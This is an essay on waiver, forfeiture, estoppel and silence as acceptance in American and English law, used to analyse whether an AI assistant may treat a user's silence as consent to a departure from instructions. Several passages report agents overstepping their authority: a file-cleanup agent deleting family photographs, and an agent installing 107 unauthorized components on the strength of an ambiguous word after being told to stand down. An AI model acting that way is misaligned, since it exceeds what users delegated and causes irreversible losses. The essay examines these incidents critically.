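# Knowing waiver and silence as consent, in law and in instructions to AI

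## What do waiver and assent by silence mean, and why do they matter for AI?

Waiver is the legal term for giving up a right on purpose, and as a rule a person can waive only a right they know they have. Similarly, someone who receives an offer and does not answer has usually not accepted it, unless they had a duty to speak, meaning that the circumstances made it reasonable to expect an objection. Judges developed both rules for disputes between people, but much the same question now comes up with AI assistants, which may work for weeks on an instruction that the user gave once. If the assistant departs from the instruction and the user does not complain, has the user agreed?

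Take a small case. A user asks an assistant for a weekly digest of new research and tells it to cite only peer-reviewed papers, that is, papers that other specialists have checked before publication. For two weeks the assistant does so. From week three it also includes preprints, which researchers post online before any such check. Eight weeks go by and the user does not object. That silence could have come about in quite different ways:

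- (A) The user never saw the preprints.
- (B) The assistant recorded the change only in a log, and the user did not open the log.
- (C) The user saw the preprints but had forgotten the instruction.
- (D) The first line of the digest reported the change, and the user did not reply.
- (E) The user replied on another matter, say to ask for shorter summaries, and did not object.

Several of these cases look the same to the assistant, because it can tell whether it reported the change but usually not whether the user looked at it or remembered it.

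The user meant the instruction to hold until they changed it, so each preprint is a deviation from it, not a sensible guess about something the user had left open. Lawyers make the same distinction for human agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent whose principal (the person the agent acts for) wants a document sent by overnight mail. If the principal named no courier, the agent may pick one, because agency law gives agents whatever authority they reasonably understand the task to need. The agent no longer has that choice if the principal named FedEx. Likewise, "only peer-reviewed" leaves the AI no discretion to use preprints.

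Agents delete files and spend money, and their users often find out late. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly documented incidents in which deployed agents failed the people using or encountering them. In 261 of them, the agent went beyond what the user understood they had delegated, and in 38, the user could not tell what the agent was doing, had done or would do next. One person asked Claude Cowork, an agent that works on a user's own files, to clean up a desktop, and could not see which files it was removing until a folder with roughly 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. The incidents come from two public databases, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, and deviations that no one noticed are the least likely to be recorded.

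An agent can also infer consent from very weak evidence. Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, reconstruct an incident at a university lab. The lab's principal investigator had decided against installing a software tool, and a second AI agent had told the first to stand down. The first agent acknowledged this. Hours later, in a conversation about the same tool, the investigator said "continué", which in that person's bilingual habit meant roughly "keep talking". The agent answered "with your approval, I will proceed to install", started in the same turn, and installed 107 unauthorized components. Cuadros and Maiga grant that the word was ambiguous and could be heard as a soft endorsement, but they argue that an ambiguous cue is not enough to authorize a consequential act. The same reasoning applies more strongly to silence, which is even weaker evidence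 of consent.

### The legal vocabulary

The standard American definition of *waiver* is the "intentional relinquishment or abandonment of a known right". The U.S. Supreme Court repeated it in *United States v. Olano* (1993), quoting a 1938 decision. A diner who ordered fish, gets chicken and tells the waiter "never mind, I'll have this" has waived the right to the fish, because they know the order is wrong and choose to accept it.

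*Forfeiture* is losing a right by failing to assert it in time, whether or not one meant to give it up. A shopper who has thirty days to return a kettle but waits until day thirty-one loses the right to a refund, even if they always meant to return it.

The *Olano* case shows why the difference between waiver and silence matters. At a criminal trial in 1987, the judge let two alternate jurors sit in on the jury's deliberations, which a federal rule forbade. None of the defence lawyers objected. On appeal, Justice O'Connor explained that if a defendant has waived a rule, breaking it is not an error. If the defendant has merely failed to object, there is still an error, but an appeals court may correct it only if it was plain and, in most cases, only if the defendant can show that it did harm. The defendants could not show harm, and they lost. A defendant who stays silent therefore keeps a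 claim, but a weaker one. Had these defendants objected at the time, the government would have had to prove that the error was harmless.

Justice Kennedy also noted that in a long trial, a lawyer may let a judge's proposal pass to concentrate on matters that seem more pressing. He thought a court should not put lawyers in the position of having to object to a suggestion that compromises the rules. People who read a weekly digest between other jobs are in a similar situation.

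Even spoken assent is not always a waiver. In *United States v. Brito* (2020), the trial judge misstated the defendant's criminal history and the defence lawyer said "no objection". The government argued that such affirmative assent is automatically a waiver. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that rule. It looked at the whole record and held that the lawyer had only forfeited the point.

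*Estoppel* bars a person from asserting a right when their words or conduct led someone else to rely on their not asserting it. For example, if a lender tells a friend to skip this month's repayment and the friend spends the money on a train ticket, the lender cannot then call the payment late. Because estoppel depends on the friend's reliance, it can bind a lender who never decided to give up any right.

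*Assent* is agreement that a person shows through words, acts or, in exceptional cases, silence. Someone who gets into a taxi and gives an address has assented to pay the fare, even if nobody mentioned it.

*Notice* is information delivered to a person, whether or not they read it. A gas company that puts a card about Tuesday's shut-off through every door has given notice even to a resident who throws the card away unread. Under New York's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model statute behind most American sales law, a person notifies another by taking the steps reasonably required to inform them in the ordinary course, "whether or not the other person actually comes to know of it" (New York State Senate, *Notice; Knowledge*). This test favors the sender, but the steps must still be reasonable, so leaving the card under a doormat would probably not count.

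*Actual knowledge* is what a person in fact knows. The resident who read the card and cooked on Monday has it. *Constructive knowledge* is what courts treat a person as knowing because that person could or should have found it out, such as the hole in the roof that a house buyer missed by never going upstairs. In *Intel Corporation Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that an employee does not necessarily have actual knowledge of disclosures he received but did not read or cannot recall reading.

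These terms at least let us identify what would be in dispute in each version of the digest. In Case B, the dispute is about notice, specifically whether writing to a log counts as a step reasonably required to inform the user. Case C is odder because the user has actual knowledge of the preprints but has forgotten the instruction that ruled them out, whereas the diner knew both what they had ordered and what had arrived.

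### Three things "approved" can mean

Early lawyers used "waiver" to describe a thief throwing away stolen goods while fleeing. Page mentions this in *The Law Of Contracts* and complains, in effect, that the modern usage is not much more precise. Lawyers now use the word for several different results, however they come about. After a breach of contract, the wronged party may give up the right to treat the contract as over, or may give up the claim for damages. For example, a family whose kitchen fitter runs three weeks late can give up the first right by letting the fitter finish the job, and still claim the cost of takeaway meals.

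"The user approved the preprints" is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that the user forgives the assistant for the preprints it has already sent, that the user permits it to keep sending them, or only that the user would probably be content if asked.

These come apart easily. A user who writes "no harm done, but journals only from now on" forgives and does not permit. Another user has quoted a preprint in a grant application, is annoyed about it, and still decides that preprints are worth having as long as the assistant labels them. That user permits the future ones, on a condition, and has forgiven nothing. (Page records a matching rule for conditional waivers: if the condition is broken, the waiver is inoperative.)

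Forgiving and permitting are things a user does, whereas "the user would probably be content" is a prediction somebody else makes. That prediction can be true of a user who never opened a digest, so it doesn't show that the user has forgiven or permitted anything.

Software practitioners seem to feel this difference when they work with agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) uses interviews and a follow-up survey to study how practitioners make permission decisions.

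Participants cared about whether the system allowed an action, but also whether the action matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The study recommends that permission systems keep what an agent may do separate from what the user requested. In the digest example, an assistant with access to a preprint server has permission to use it, but no request from the user to do so.

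Eight weeks of silence may be decent evidence for one sense of "approved" but poor evidence for another, so it matters which sense an assistant is using when it concludes that the user is fine with the change.

### Where the legal comparison is weak

Law is useful here because lawyers have long argued about what one person may infer from another's conduct. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make the general case for drawing on law in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend. Both fields deal with delegating to someone who acts on another's behalf, and with broad instructions that must be applied in unforeseen circumstances. One approach they describe is to use legal concepts as a blueprint for making AI systems reliable and trustworthy. But they also point out that AI systems do not currently count as legal actors,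 and that concepts built for humans, such as intent, may not suit them.

English law is in the same position. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group, published a statement on liability for AI harms. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce starts from the premise that an AI system has no legal personality and cannot itself be liable, so responsibility must fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use it.

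As Riedl and Desai note, agency in law begins when both sides agree to it, and software doesn't agree to anything. No one can penalize software either, whereas a human agent who spends $150 against a $100 limit may have to pay the extra $50. It is safe to trust a human agent's reading of an unclear situation partly because the agent can lose something by getting it wrong, which an AI assistant can't.

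The difference can also support the opposite argument. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) discusses the common-law rule that an agent may not delegate its authority without the principal's consent. The rule does not govern AI agents, since they are not agents in law, but the reason behind it may apply more strongly to them, because an AI agent can create further agents faster than any principal could review them. Something similar seems true of silence, because a user can easily miss one of the hundred small deviations an assistant might make in an hour.

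Another difference is that waiver means giving up a right, and the user seldom has a contractual right against the assistant. Any contract is with the company that provides the service. The user has given the assistant an instruction, which they can easily repeat in one line. Courts are careful about finding waiver partly because a lost right can be hard to get back, and that worry is smaller for a digest, though not for the family photographs. Estoppel fits instructions to AI least well, because it protects someone who spent money or changed plans in reliance on another person, and an assistant that goes back to citing journals has lost nothing.

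The last difference is that a court decides after the event who bears a loss, using whatever evidence the parties left behind. No judge could go back to 1987 and ask the lawyers in *Olano* whether they minded about the alternate jurors. An assistant deciding what to put in next week's digest is interpreting silence about its own conduct, which a judge is not, but it can ask the user before the digest goes out.

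## What must people know before they can waive a right?

American courts agree that a waiver requires a "known right" but have said less about what "known" means. English judges have argued about that for forty years, and in November 2025 their answer cost a housing association about £3.9 million.

### The American formula

The definition of waiver that Justice O'Connor used in *Olano* comes from the US Supreme Court's *Johnson v. Zerbst* (1938). Two Marines on leave, Johnson and Bridwell, were charged with passing counterfeit twenty-dollar notes in Charleston, South Carolina, and spent two months in jail because they could not make bail. On January 23, 1935, they first learned of the indictment and were tried, convicted and sentenced to four and a half years. Neither had a lawyer at the trial. They told the judge this but, when asked, said they were ready to go ahead. Johnson later argued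 that he had not known he had a right to a lawyer.

The US Supreme Court did not treat Johnson's statement that he was ready for trial as consent to go without a lawyer. It repeated that courts "indulge every reasonable presumption against waiver" of fundamental constitutional rights, and said that whether Johnson had waived this one intelligently depended on the circumstances, including his background and experience. Justice Black added a reason particular to the right to counsel. The right exists to protect people from their own ignorance of the law, so it would be worth little if they could lose it through that ignorance. The Court did not free Johnson but sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether he had knowingly given up the right. Johnson had to prove that he had not, because he was challenging a conviction that was already final.

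Justice Black's reason doesn't apply to every right. A builder's right to reject a late load of gravel, for example, does not exist to protect the ignorant. In *Olano*, Justice O'Connor allowed for such differences, writing that how informed or voluntary a choice must be depends on the right at stake. Her example of a waiver is a guilty plea. A defendant who knowingly and voluntarily enters one cannot later complain about having had no trial.

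Forfeiture requires no such choice. Westen (1977), in *Away from Waiver*, adds that a defendant can forfeit a defence even if asserting it would always have carried some disadvantage. In the *Olano* trial, the judge raised the question of whether alternate jurors could sit in on deliberations on three successive days. On the second day, the lawyer for one of the two men who later appealed seemed to ask that the alternates stay out. On the third, a co-defendant's lawyer agreed that they could go in, and everyone else kept quiet. The Supreme Court treated that silence as forfeiture.

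The formula refers only to the person who holds the right. In *Morgan v. Sundance, Inc.* (2022), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether harm to the other side matters too. Robyn Morgan, an hourly worker at a Taco Bell restaurant that Sundance owned, had signed an agreement to take any employment dispute to arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court. She sued over unpaid overtime anyway. Sundance could have insisted on arbitration at once, but it first asked the court to dismiss the suit, then filed fourteen defences that did not mention arbitration, and then tried mediation. It asked for arbitration nearly eight months after Morgan sued.

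Nine federal appeals courts had a rule that delay of this kind waives the right to arbitrate only if it harms the other party. Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous US Supreme Court, held that they had no authority to invent a special rule for arbitration. When federal courts decide whether someone has waived a right, including a contractual one, they ordinarily look at what that person did and seldom at the effect on the opponent. The holding is narrow because the Court only assumed that waiver was the right framework, and it left the lower court free to treat the delay as forfeiture.

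Still, the reasoning shows that a waiver does not depend on harm to the other party. If Sundance knew of its right and litigated anyway, it makes no difference whether Morgan lost money. Morgan's legal bills also could not have made up for Sundance's lack of knowledge if it had not known of the right.

Sundance excused its delay by saying that it had asked for arbitration as soon as a 2019 decision made clear that the hearing would cover Morgan alone and not a whole group of workers. The Court did not need to decide the harder question of whether a right is "known" to someone who knows that it exists but is unsure what it entitles them to.

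### Knowing the facts and knowing the right

A train arrives two hours late on a railway that pays compensation for long delays. One passenger slept the whole way and thinks the train was on time. Another knows it was late but has never heard of the compensation scheme. Neither of them claims, the first because they don't know the facts and the second because they don't know that the facts give them a right.

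In the digest example, the user who never saw the preprints (Case A) has the same problem as the sleeping passenger, while the user who saw them but had forgotten the instruction (Case C) is closer to the passenger who was awake.

In English law, a party that knowingly chooses a course inconsistent with a right can lose that right for good, which is called *waiver by election*. Typically, the party could end a contract but carries on with it instead. The Court of Appeal's *URE Energy Limited v Notting Hill Genesis* (2025) sets out the rules, drawing on Lord Goff's account in *The Kanchenjunga*, a 1990 House of Lords shipping case. The party must know the facts that create the choice. It must then act in a way that fits only one of the two courses, and communicate that choice in clear and unequivocal terms. It need not realize that the law will treat its conduct as a choice. The choice is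 final even if the other side did not rely on it.

Lord Goff expressly left open whether the party must also know that it has the right. The Court of Appeal had already held that it must, in *Peyman v Lanjani* (1985). Peyman had agreed to take over the lease of a restaurant from Lanjani, who had obtained it by what was in effect a fraud, with an associate pretending to be him when dealing with the landlord. The associate impersonated him again to get the landlord's consent to the transfer. Peyman took part in this second impersonation but, the trial judge found, did not know about the first. The first impersonation made Lanjani's title to the lease defective, which entitled Peyman to rescind (cancel) the deal. Peyman moved in and paid £10,000 after learning the facts, but did not know he could back out until he consulted new solicitors.

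All three judges held that he had not elected to go on with the deal. Lord Justice May's reasoning is perhaps the most persuasive. An election cannot be undone, and it binds a person even when the other side has lost nothing by it, so Lord Justice May did not think anyone could sensibly or justly be held to one without knowing that they had a choice. The law is thus strict about knowledge because the consequence is harsh, and it could require less knowledge if people were allowed to change their minds.

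### URE Energy v Notting Hill Genesis

Gary Ensor bought a start-up, URE Energy, to sell electricity to a single customer, the Genesis Housing Association. He wanted a 25-year contract that would pay for LED lighting and a solar farm. In September 2017, while they were still negotiating it, the two sides signed a four-year placeholder contract drafted by URE's own solicitors.

Clause 10.2 gave URE nine grounds for ending the contract. One of them, in a long sub-clause that dealt largely with insolvency, was a resolution by Genesis to merge with another body, unless the merger was solvent and URE had approved it in advance. If URE ended the contract on any of these grounds, Genesis would owe it half the contract's remaining value. Ensor skim-read the clause. He understood that URE could terminate in some circumstances and would then receive a payment, and he assumed that the long sub-clause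 was about insolvency.

In February 2018 Genesis resolved to merge with the Notting Hill Housing Trust without asking for URE's approval. In March it told its suppliers that the merger was coming and that invoicing was "business as usual" for now. Ensor did not reply. If anything he was pleased, because the merged body, Notting Hill Genesis (NHG), would have more customers for him to reach. The merger took effect in April. Ensor told his solicitors to change the name on the paperwork, and for seven months URE kept supplying electricity, sending invoices and trying to install new meters.

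By October the two sides had fallen out over when NHG should pay its bills. At the end of the month NHG broke off the talks about the 25-year contract, and URE was facing insolvency. Ensor gave notice to end the four-year contract, saying that NHG had not let URE in to change the meters. He withdrew the notice when his solicitors asked whether he had first given NHG ten days to put things right. On November 5 one of the solicitors mentioned on the telephone that the merger might have given URE a right to terminate, which Ensor had not known. Two days later the solicitors sent a new letter that relied on the merger, and URE claimed £3,946,861.

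Mrs Justice Dias, the trial judge, believed Ensor. She found that he had known about the merger all along but had not known about the right until the telephone call. She also found that if he had known about the right, the months of supply and invoices would have been a clear enough waiver, so the whole sum depended on what he knew between April and November.

NHG could not challenge those findings on appeal, so it argued that they did not matter because the law should treat everyone as knowing the terms of their own contracts. It relied on *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), in which the court held Miss L'Estrange to a clause in a document she had signed, whether or not she had read it. It also pointed to the value of certainty in business. The argument is attractive, since it seems odd that people should be better off for not having read what they sign.

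The Court of Appeal rejected NHG's argument that people should be taken to know the terms of a contract they have signed. Lord Justice Males said that *L'Estrange* is about whether a contract's terms bind the people who signed it. URE and NHG agreed that clause 10.2 bound them, but disagreed about whether URE had later chosen not to use it. He also thought it unrealistic to expect people to remember everything in long and "sometimes indigestible" contracts. NHG was badly placed to claim that anyone would know what the merger clause meant, because it had itself argued earlier that the clause gave URE no right to terminate for a solvent merger. NHG's rule has some support in Australia, where Justice Stephen adopted it in *Sargent v ASL Developments* (1974), but another judge in that case left the point open.

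Lord Justice Males called the result counter-intuitive and, on the facts, "unmeritorious", and he said that URE had "seized on" a merger to which it had never objected. But *Peyman* bound him, and he could find no principled way to confine it to rights that arise outside the contract. NHG might still have won through estoppel, which doesn't depend on what URE knew, if it could have shown that it relied on URE's conduct to its detriment. According to Sims, Wibberley and Pullar (2025), in *Waiver by election*, it could not, because URE's prices had favoured NHG. They represented URE, so their account is partisan, but they give a good reason for the ruling. A party to a contract does not generally lose a right under it without getting something in return, and waiver is an exception that is justified because the party knew it had a choice.

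The trial judge thought that URE would probably have approved the merger if Genesis had asked in advance. This is "approved" in the third sense from the previous section, the prediction that someone would be content if asked. It did not help NHG, because URE had not in fact approved anything and the court did not accept probable approval as a substitute.

The UK Supreme Court could overrule *Peyman*, since *The Kanchenjunga* left the question open. So far there is no sign that it will have the chance in *URE*, which does not appear in its *Permission to Appeal* lists for January to March, April, June or July 2026.

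### The case against requiring knowledge of the right

*Peyman* has serious critics, and the Court of Appeal quoted them at length. The facts of *URE* are close to those the critics would have chosen to discredit *Peyman*.

The best argument for judging waiver by outward signs comes from the rest of contract law. People in business can't see into each other's minds, so courts judge agreement by what people say and do. Someone who signs has agreed, whatever their private reservations. In a 2015 insurance case, Mr Justice Leggatt argued that the use of rights should depend on outward signs of intention in the same way. NHG saw a supplier that knew about the merger and kept sending bills, and it is hard to say what other sign it should have looked for.

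Ignorance of the law is also ordinarily no defence. Kenneth Handley, a former Australian judge, noted in 2006 that a mistake of fact may excuse a criminal defendant but a mistake of law will not. It would be strange to treat a company with solicitors more leniently than a criminal defendant. Partly for this reason, Andrews, Tettenborn and Virgo find *Peyman* "difficult to defend" in a 2023 textbook. They would require only that the party knew the facts that trigger the right.

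Whoever alleges a waiver has to prove what the other side knew, and the best evidence is often in confidential letters from lawyers. Handley feared that the rule would encourage perjury and reward people who do not seek advice. *URE* supports the second fear, because Ensor did better by not asking his solicitors in April what the merger meant for the contract. If he had asked, they would presumably have found the clause, and he would have lost the right by carrying on.

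Lord Justice Males accepted much of this criticism and denied only that *Peyman* is unprincipled. He said it rests on the principle that it is unfair to take a choice away from people who do not know they have it, but that this principle conflicts with commercial parties' need to know where they stand. He also observed, in brackets, that even the critics think the party must actually know the *facts*.

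The remark in brackets deserves more attention than he gave it. If only outward conduct mattered, a supplier that had never heard of the merger and went on sending invoices would also have waived its right. None of the critics takes that view, so everyone in this dispute gives some weight to what was in the party's mind. All would agree that the sleeping passenger has waived nothing, but they disagree about the passenger who was awake. The critics could reasonably defend requiring knowledge of the facts but not of the right, because knowledge of the facts is much easier to prove. NHG needed only its March letter to show that Ensor knew about the merger, but it had no document to show what he understood about clause 10.2.

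The rule also gives less protection in practice than it appears to. A judge may read a contract as giving a right only for a reasonable time, after which the right lapses whether or not anyone knew of it. Lord Wilberforce took that approach to a shipowner's right to withdraw a ship when the hirer paid late, though nobody argued for it in *URE*. The parties can also write a deadline into the contract. Conventus Law's *UK – Is Ignorance Really Bliss*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird, suggests that a deadline would probably have defeated URE's claim.

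Judges can also disbelieve people who claim they did not know about a right. A landlord who says he did not know he could retake a property from a tenant in breach, for example, will probably not be believed. Lord Justice Males acknowledged that this safeguard is weaker when the right is in the small print, as URE's was.

Courts presume that a party with a lawyer has received proper advice and knows its rights. To rebut the presumption, the party generally has to disclose its lawyers' confidential files, as URE did. Even Mr Justice Leggatt accepted that this made the rule less unfair. According to the Bird & Bird commentary, a larger and more sophisticated company than URE would probably find it harder to persuade a judge that it did not know its rights.

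### When someone ought to have known

NHG also argued that the knowledge was "obviously available" to Ensor, in a phrase from an earlier case, because he had only to open the contract or ring his solicitors. If that had been enough, constructive knowledge would count as actual knowledge, and the *Peyman* rule would mean very little, because almost anyone can find out what their contract says by reading it.

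The Court of Appeal read the phrase much more narrowly, to mean what lawyers call *blind-eye knowledge*, which is deliberately choosing not to discover what is plainly there to discover. Suppose Ensor had received an email from his solicitors with the subject line "Your right to terminate after the merger", and had left it unopened so that he could plead ignorance later. A court would treat him as knowing what it said. In fact, Ensor suspected nothing, and because he was happy with the merger, he had no reason to look for a way out of the contract.

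American authority requires less knowledge. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of contract law published by the American Law Institute in 1981, covers people who promise to perform although a condition in their favour has not been met. For example, a homeowner may tell a builder that she will pay even though the architect has not issued the certificate the contract requires. Under the *Restatement*, she needs only to have known, *or had reason to know*, the essential facts, whether or not she understood their legal effect. The *Restatement* warns that the familiar phrase "known right" can mislead people on this point.

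The *Restatement* therefore requires less of both kinds of knowledge than *Peyman* does, and Ensor would probably have lost under such a rule. But the rule does not cover everyone who could have found something out, for two reasons. First, a person has "reason to know" a fact only when they already have information from which an ordinary person would infer it. Second, the rule is about how much a person must know for their promise to bind them. The homeowner has made a promise, but it is not obvious that somebody who has said and done nothing has made one.

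Case B raises this issue because the user could have opened the log but perhaps knew of nothing that would have made an ordinary person suspect a change.

### Does knowing silence show an intention to waive?

Even if someone knew what was going on, understood that they could object, and said nothing, the formula still requires that they gave up the right on purpose. The person alleging a waiver has to prove this intent.

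The Michigan Supreme Court's *Quality Products and Concepts Company v Nagel Precision, Inc* (2003) involved a very strong case of knowing silence. Quality Products sold goods for Nagel on commission under a contract that excluded sales to machine tool suppliers. The contract also required written consent for any change, and said that Nagel would not waive any right by delay or by failing to insist on strict compliance. Quality Products sold to two machine tool suppliers anyway and wanted its commission. A lower court had ended the case without a trial, so the justices had to take the facts in the light most favourable to Quality Products. They assumed that Nagel knew about the sales effort, knew that Quality Products expected to be paid for it, and did not object until the sales had gone through.

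Justice Young, writing for the majority, held that this was not a waiver. "Mere knowing silence generally cannot constitute waiver", he wrote. Changing a contract, like making one, requires both parties to agree, so one party cannot change it by departing from its terms while the other keeps quiet. Conduct can show that both agreed, but the evidence has to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases. He contrasted a Michigan decision from 1918, in which a contractor had pointed out that the contract required written permission for extra work, and the customer's agent replied that they were not children and would pay for whatever they ordered. Nagel, on the facts alleged, had given no such assurance, and its silence amounted only to forfeiture.

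The clause against waiver did not settle the matter, because parties who can agree to such a clause can also agree to drop it. Justice Young treated the clause as evidence of what silence meant between these two companies, since they had agreed at the outset that it would mean nothing.

Justice Kelly, who dissented in part, would have let a jury decide. Quality Products said it had repeatedly told Nagel's vice-president which companies it was approaching, and that Nagel said nothing, took the money from the sales and then refused to pay the commission. Kelly cited a passage in *Williston*, a leading treatise, under which knowing silence may amount to waiver if it lasts long enough and the other side is harmed by relying on it. She acknowledged that the last element, harmful reliance, comes from estoppel. She objected that, on the majority's reading, the companies had in effect agreed that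 one could cheat the other.

She also thought that if Nagel kept quiet about an approach to company A, the clause would preserve Nagel's right to object when Quality Products turned to company B. It would not let Nagel keep quiet, take the proceeds from A and refuse to pay for them. In her view, silence could excuse a past departure without permitting the next one, much as the user in the digest example might forgive some preprints without permitting more.

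Justice Kelly's strongest fact is that Nagel took the money, which goes beyond silence, but that fact is ambiguous. The contract excluded these sales from commission, so a company relying on the contract as written would also have kept the money. URE, by contrast, went on delivering electricity, sending invoices and pressing to fit new meters, which made sense only if the contract continued. The Court of Appeal thought this was enough to show an intention to carry on. It would have found a waiver, despite a clause in URE's contract much like Nagel's, if Ensor had known of the right.

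Silence alone rarely has only one possible explanation. A person who knows they could object isn't silent out of ignorance, but they may be indifferent, want to avoid a quarrel, or be waiting for a better moment to complain.

English law limits how long a person can delay a choice. In *The Kanchenjunga*, Lord Goff said that if a person goes on without choosing, "the time may come when the law takes the decision out of his hands". NHG relied on this sentence, but Lord Justice Males held that it did not apply, because Lord Goff was speaking of people who knew both the facts and their right. A person without that knowledge does not make an election through the passage of time alone, so URE had not made one by letting seven months pass.

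## Why is silence rarely acceptance of an offer?

The URE Energy dispute was about whether the company had given up a right under an existing contract. Someone who receives an offer usually has no contract yet, and ordinarily their silence does not create one. English lawyers trace this rule to a dispute over a horse.

### The uncle's letter

In December 1860 Paul Felthouse, a London builder, talked to his nephew John about buying one of John's horses. John was about to auction his farming stock. Paul thought he had bought the horse for £30, but John thought the price was 30 guineas (£31 10s). On January 1 John wrote to correct the mistake. Paul replied the next day, offering to split the difference, and wrote, "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine" at £30 15s.

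John did not reply. Before the auction on February 25, he told the auctioneer, William Bindley, that he had already sold the horse. Bindley suggested leaving it in the sale and buying it back himself, free of charge. But Bindley forgot the plan and sold the horse to a Mr Glover for £33. John's father had watched the bidding rise and assumed it was part of the plan. Bindley and John both wrote to Paul to apologize, and John called the horse "the one I sold to you".

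Paul sued Bindley for conversion, which means dealing with someone else's property as if it were one's own. He could win only if the horse already belonged to him on the day of the auction. He won £33 at trial, but the Court of Common Pleas ruled against him in *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862). Mr Justice Willes accepted that John "in his own mind" meant his uncle to have the horse for £30 15s. But John had not told his uncle this or done anything to bind himself, and Paul "had no right to impose" a sale that John could avoid only by writing back to refuse. Paul's letter was an open offer, which John could have accepted by writing and Paul could have withdrawn at any time before that.

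It is an odd case to have made the rule famous, because talk of imposing a sale suggests an unwilling seller, and John was willing. He had also done more than keep quiet, since he had told Bindley about the sale. *Communication Of Acceptance*, a treatise chapter, defends the court on this point by arguing that an offeror may name an act that will count as acceptance, but Paul had not named telling a third person. That is true, but Paul had said that silence would count, and John did not reply to him.

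A better defence is that Paul was suing the auctioneer, Bindley, and not his nephew John. Mr Justice Keating thought that a dispute between Paul and John would probably have been harder to decide, but that against Bindley all that mattered was who owned the horse on February 25. Ownership affects people who have never seen the letters. If the horse had become Paul's because of what John was thinking, Mr Glover, who bid for it in public, would have bought a horse that John no longer owned. Bindley deserves less sympathy, since John had told him the horse was already sold, but Willes pointed out that John might also have had a claim against Bindley.

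Either man could also have changed his mind before the auction. If John had decided on February 20 that £30 15s was too little and sold the horse to a neighbour, Paul could hardly have accused him of breaking a promise, because John had only left a letter unanswered. If John was still free to sell elsewhere, it is hard to see how the horse could already have been Paul's.

A statute of 1677 also required a written note of a sale like this one, and John's letter came two days after the auction. Willes thought John was probably accepting the offer for the first time in that letter. Even if there had been an earlier spoken bargain, Willes would not let the letter retroactively change the position of third parties.

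Austen-Baker (2006), in *Offeree silence and contractual agreement*, found the rule still "alive and well", though inconvenient for judges eager to find an agreement.

### Judging by outward signs

Willes's refusal to act on John's private intention fits what lawyers call the *objective theory* of assent, the outward test of agreement that *Peyman*'s critics wanted to extend to waiver. Courts had looked for a "meeting of the minds" for centuries before they adopted this theory, according to Verkerke's *Contract Formation*.

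Braucher writes in *Offer and Acceptance in the Second Restatement* (1964) that "one can agree by negligently appearing to agree". In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Assent*, the court applied the theory to an agreement that one party said was a joke. After several drinks, A. H. Zehmer wrote on the back of a restaurant bill that he and his wife agreed to sell their farm to W. O. Lucy for $50,000, and the couple signed it. Zehmer later said that he had been drunk, that he was only trying to make Lucy admit he didn't have the money, and that he had whispered to his wife that it was a joke. The court did not believe that he was joking, but held that it would have made no difference, because Lucy reasonably took him to be serious.

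John Felthouse had the opposite problem, since he meant to agree and gave his uncle no sign of it.

The theory might seem to help an offeror like Paul, who had told John in advance how he would read silence. Under section 19 of the Second Restatement, a person can show assent by failing to act, but only if they intend that conduct and know, or have reason to know, that the other side may infer assent from it. Someone who never received the letter because it was lost in the post does not meet that test, but someone who reads it and puts it in a drawer seems to, because they mean not to reply and know what the sender will think.

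However, section 19 sets only minimum conditions, and conduct can meet them without amounting to an agreement. The theory also depends on what it is *reasonable* to infer, which an offeror cannot settle by announcing what he will infer. If a man tells his neighbours that he will treat an unmown lawn as an order for one of his lawnmowers, he still cannot reasonably infer from long grass that a neighbour wants one.

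### Three reasons for the rule

Samuel Williston, whose treatise Justice Kelly cited in the Michigan case, was the chief drafter of the first *Restatement of Contracts* (1932). His *When Silence And Inaction May Amount To Assent* starts from the position that people generally have a right not to reply to offers. Three arguments support that position, and they do not all cover the same cases.

One reason, which Williston gives, is that silence is ambiguous. Suppose a firm offers a product to 1,000 households, and 50 of them want it. If 40 of those 50 order it, 960 households stay silent, and only ten of them wanted the product. Because people who want something tend to say so, silence suggests, if anything, that a household doesn't want the product.

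The firm could change this by announcing that silence will count as an order, since all 50 willing households could then keep quiet. But if half of the other 950 never get round to refusing, fewer than one in ten of the silent households will be willing. More than 900 of the unwilling households would have to refuse before most of the silent ones were willing.

Even so, silence's ambiguity is a reason to ask for more evidence, and sometimes there is some. The evidence in *Felthouse* was good because John told Bindley about the sale before anything had gone wrong, when he had no obvious reason to make it up. Acts can be ambiguous too, as the commentary to the first *Restatement* admits, and courts deal with that by finding out what the person meant.

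Silence is ambiguous, and an offeror should not have to guess what it means. Williams (1931), in *Restatement of the Law of Contracts of the American Law Institute*, reprints the rule that an acceptance must be unequivocal, with the example of a merchant who does not accept an order by replying that it will receive his attention. If even a mildly encouraging reply is not acceptance, it would be strange if silence were. But Paul had offered to do without an answer, so he needed this protection less.

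Another argument, based on freedom, is that nobody should be able to make a stranger choose between answering a letter and being bound by it. Williston quotes the New Hampshire case *Prescott v. Jones* (1898), in which the court said that an offeror cannot word his offer so as to make someone "refuse it at the peril of being held to have accepted it".

The burden of a single letter seems small. Refusing takes a stamp and a few minutes, and John was no stranger, having started the correspondence himself. But if Paul may treat silence as acceptance, so may everyone else, and a person who spent a month in hospital could come home bound by many purchases. The argument's main weakness is that it protects only people who do not want the deal. It gives no reason to deny the deal to someone who wants it, or to release the person who offered it.

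Williston suggested that people should lose the right to stay silent when they could easily prevent a damaging misunderstanding by speaking and know that the other side will take their silence for assent. Past dealings, or taking the benefit of what someone offers, can also make silence binding.

The remaining argument is that if silence bound people, senders would profit from offers that nobody read. Sellers would have a reason to send long letters when many people are on holiday, and to put the price where readers would probably miss it.

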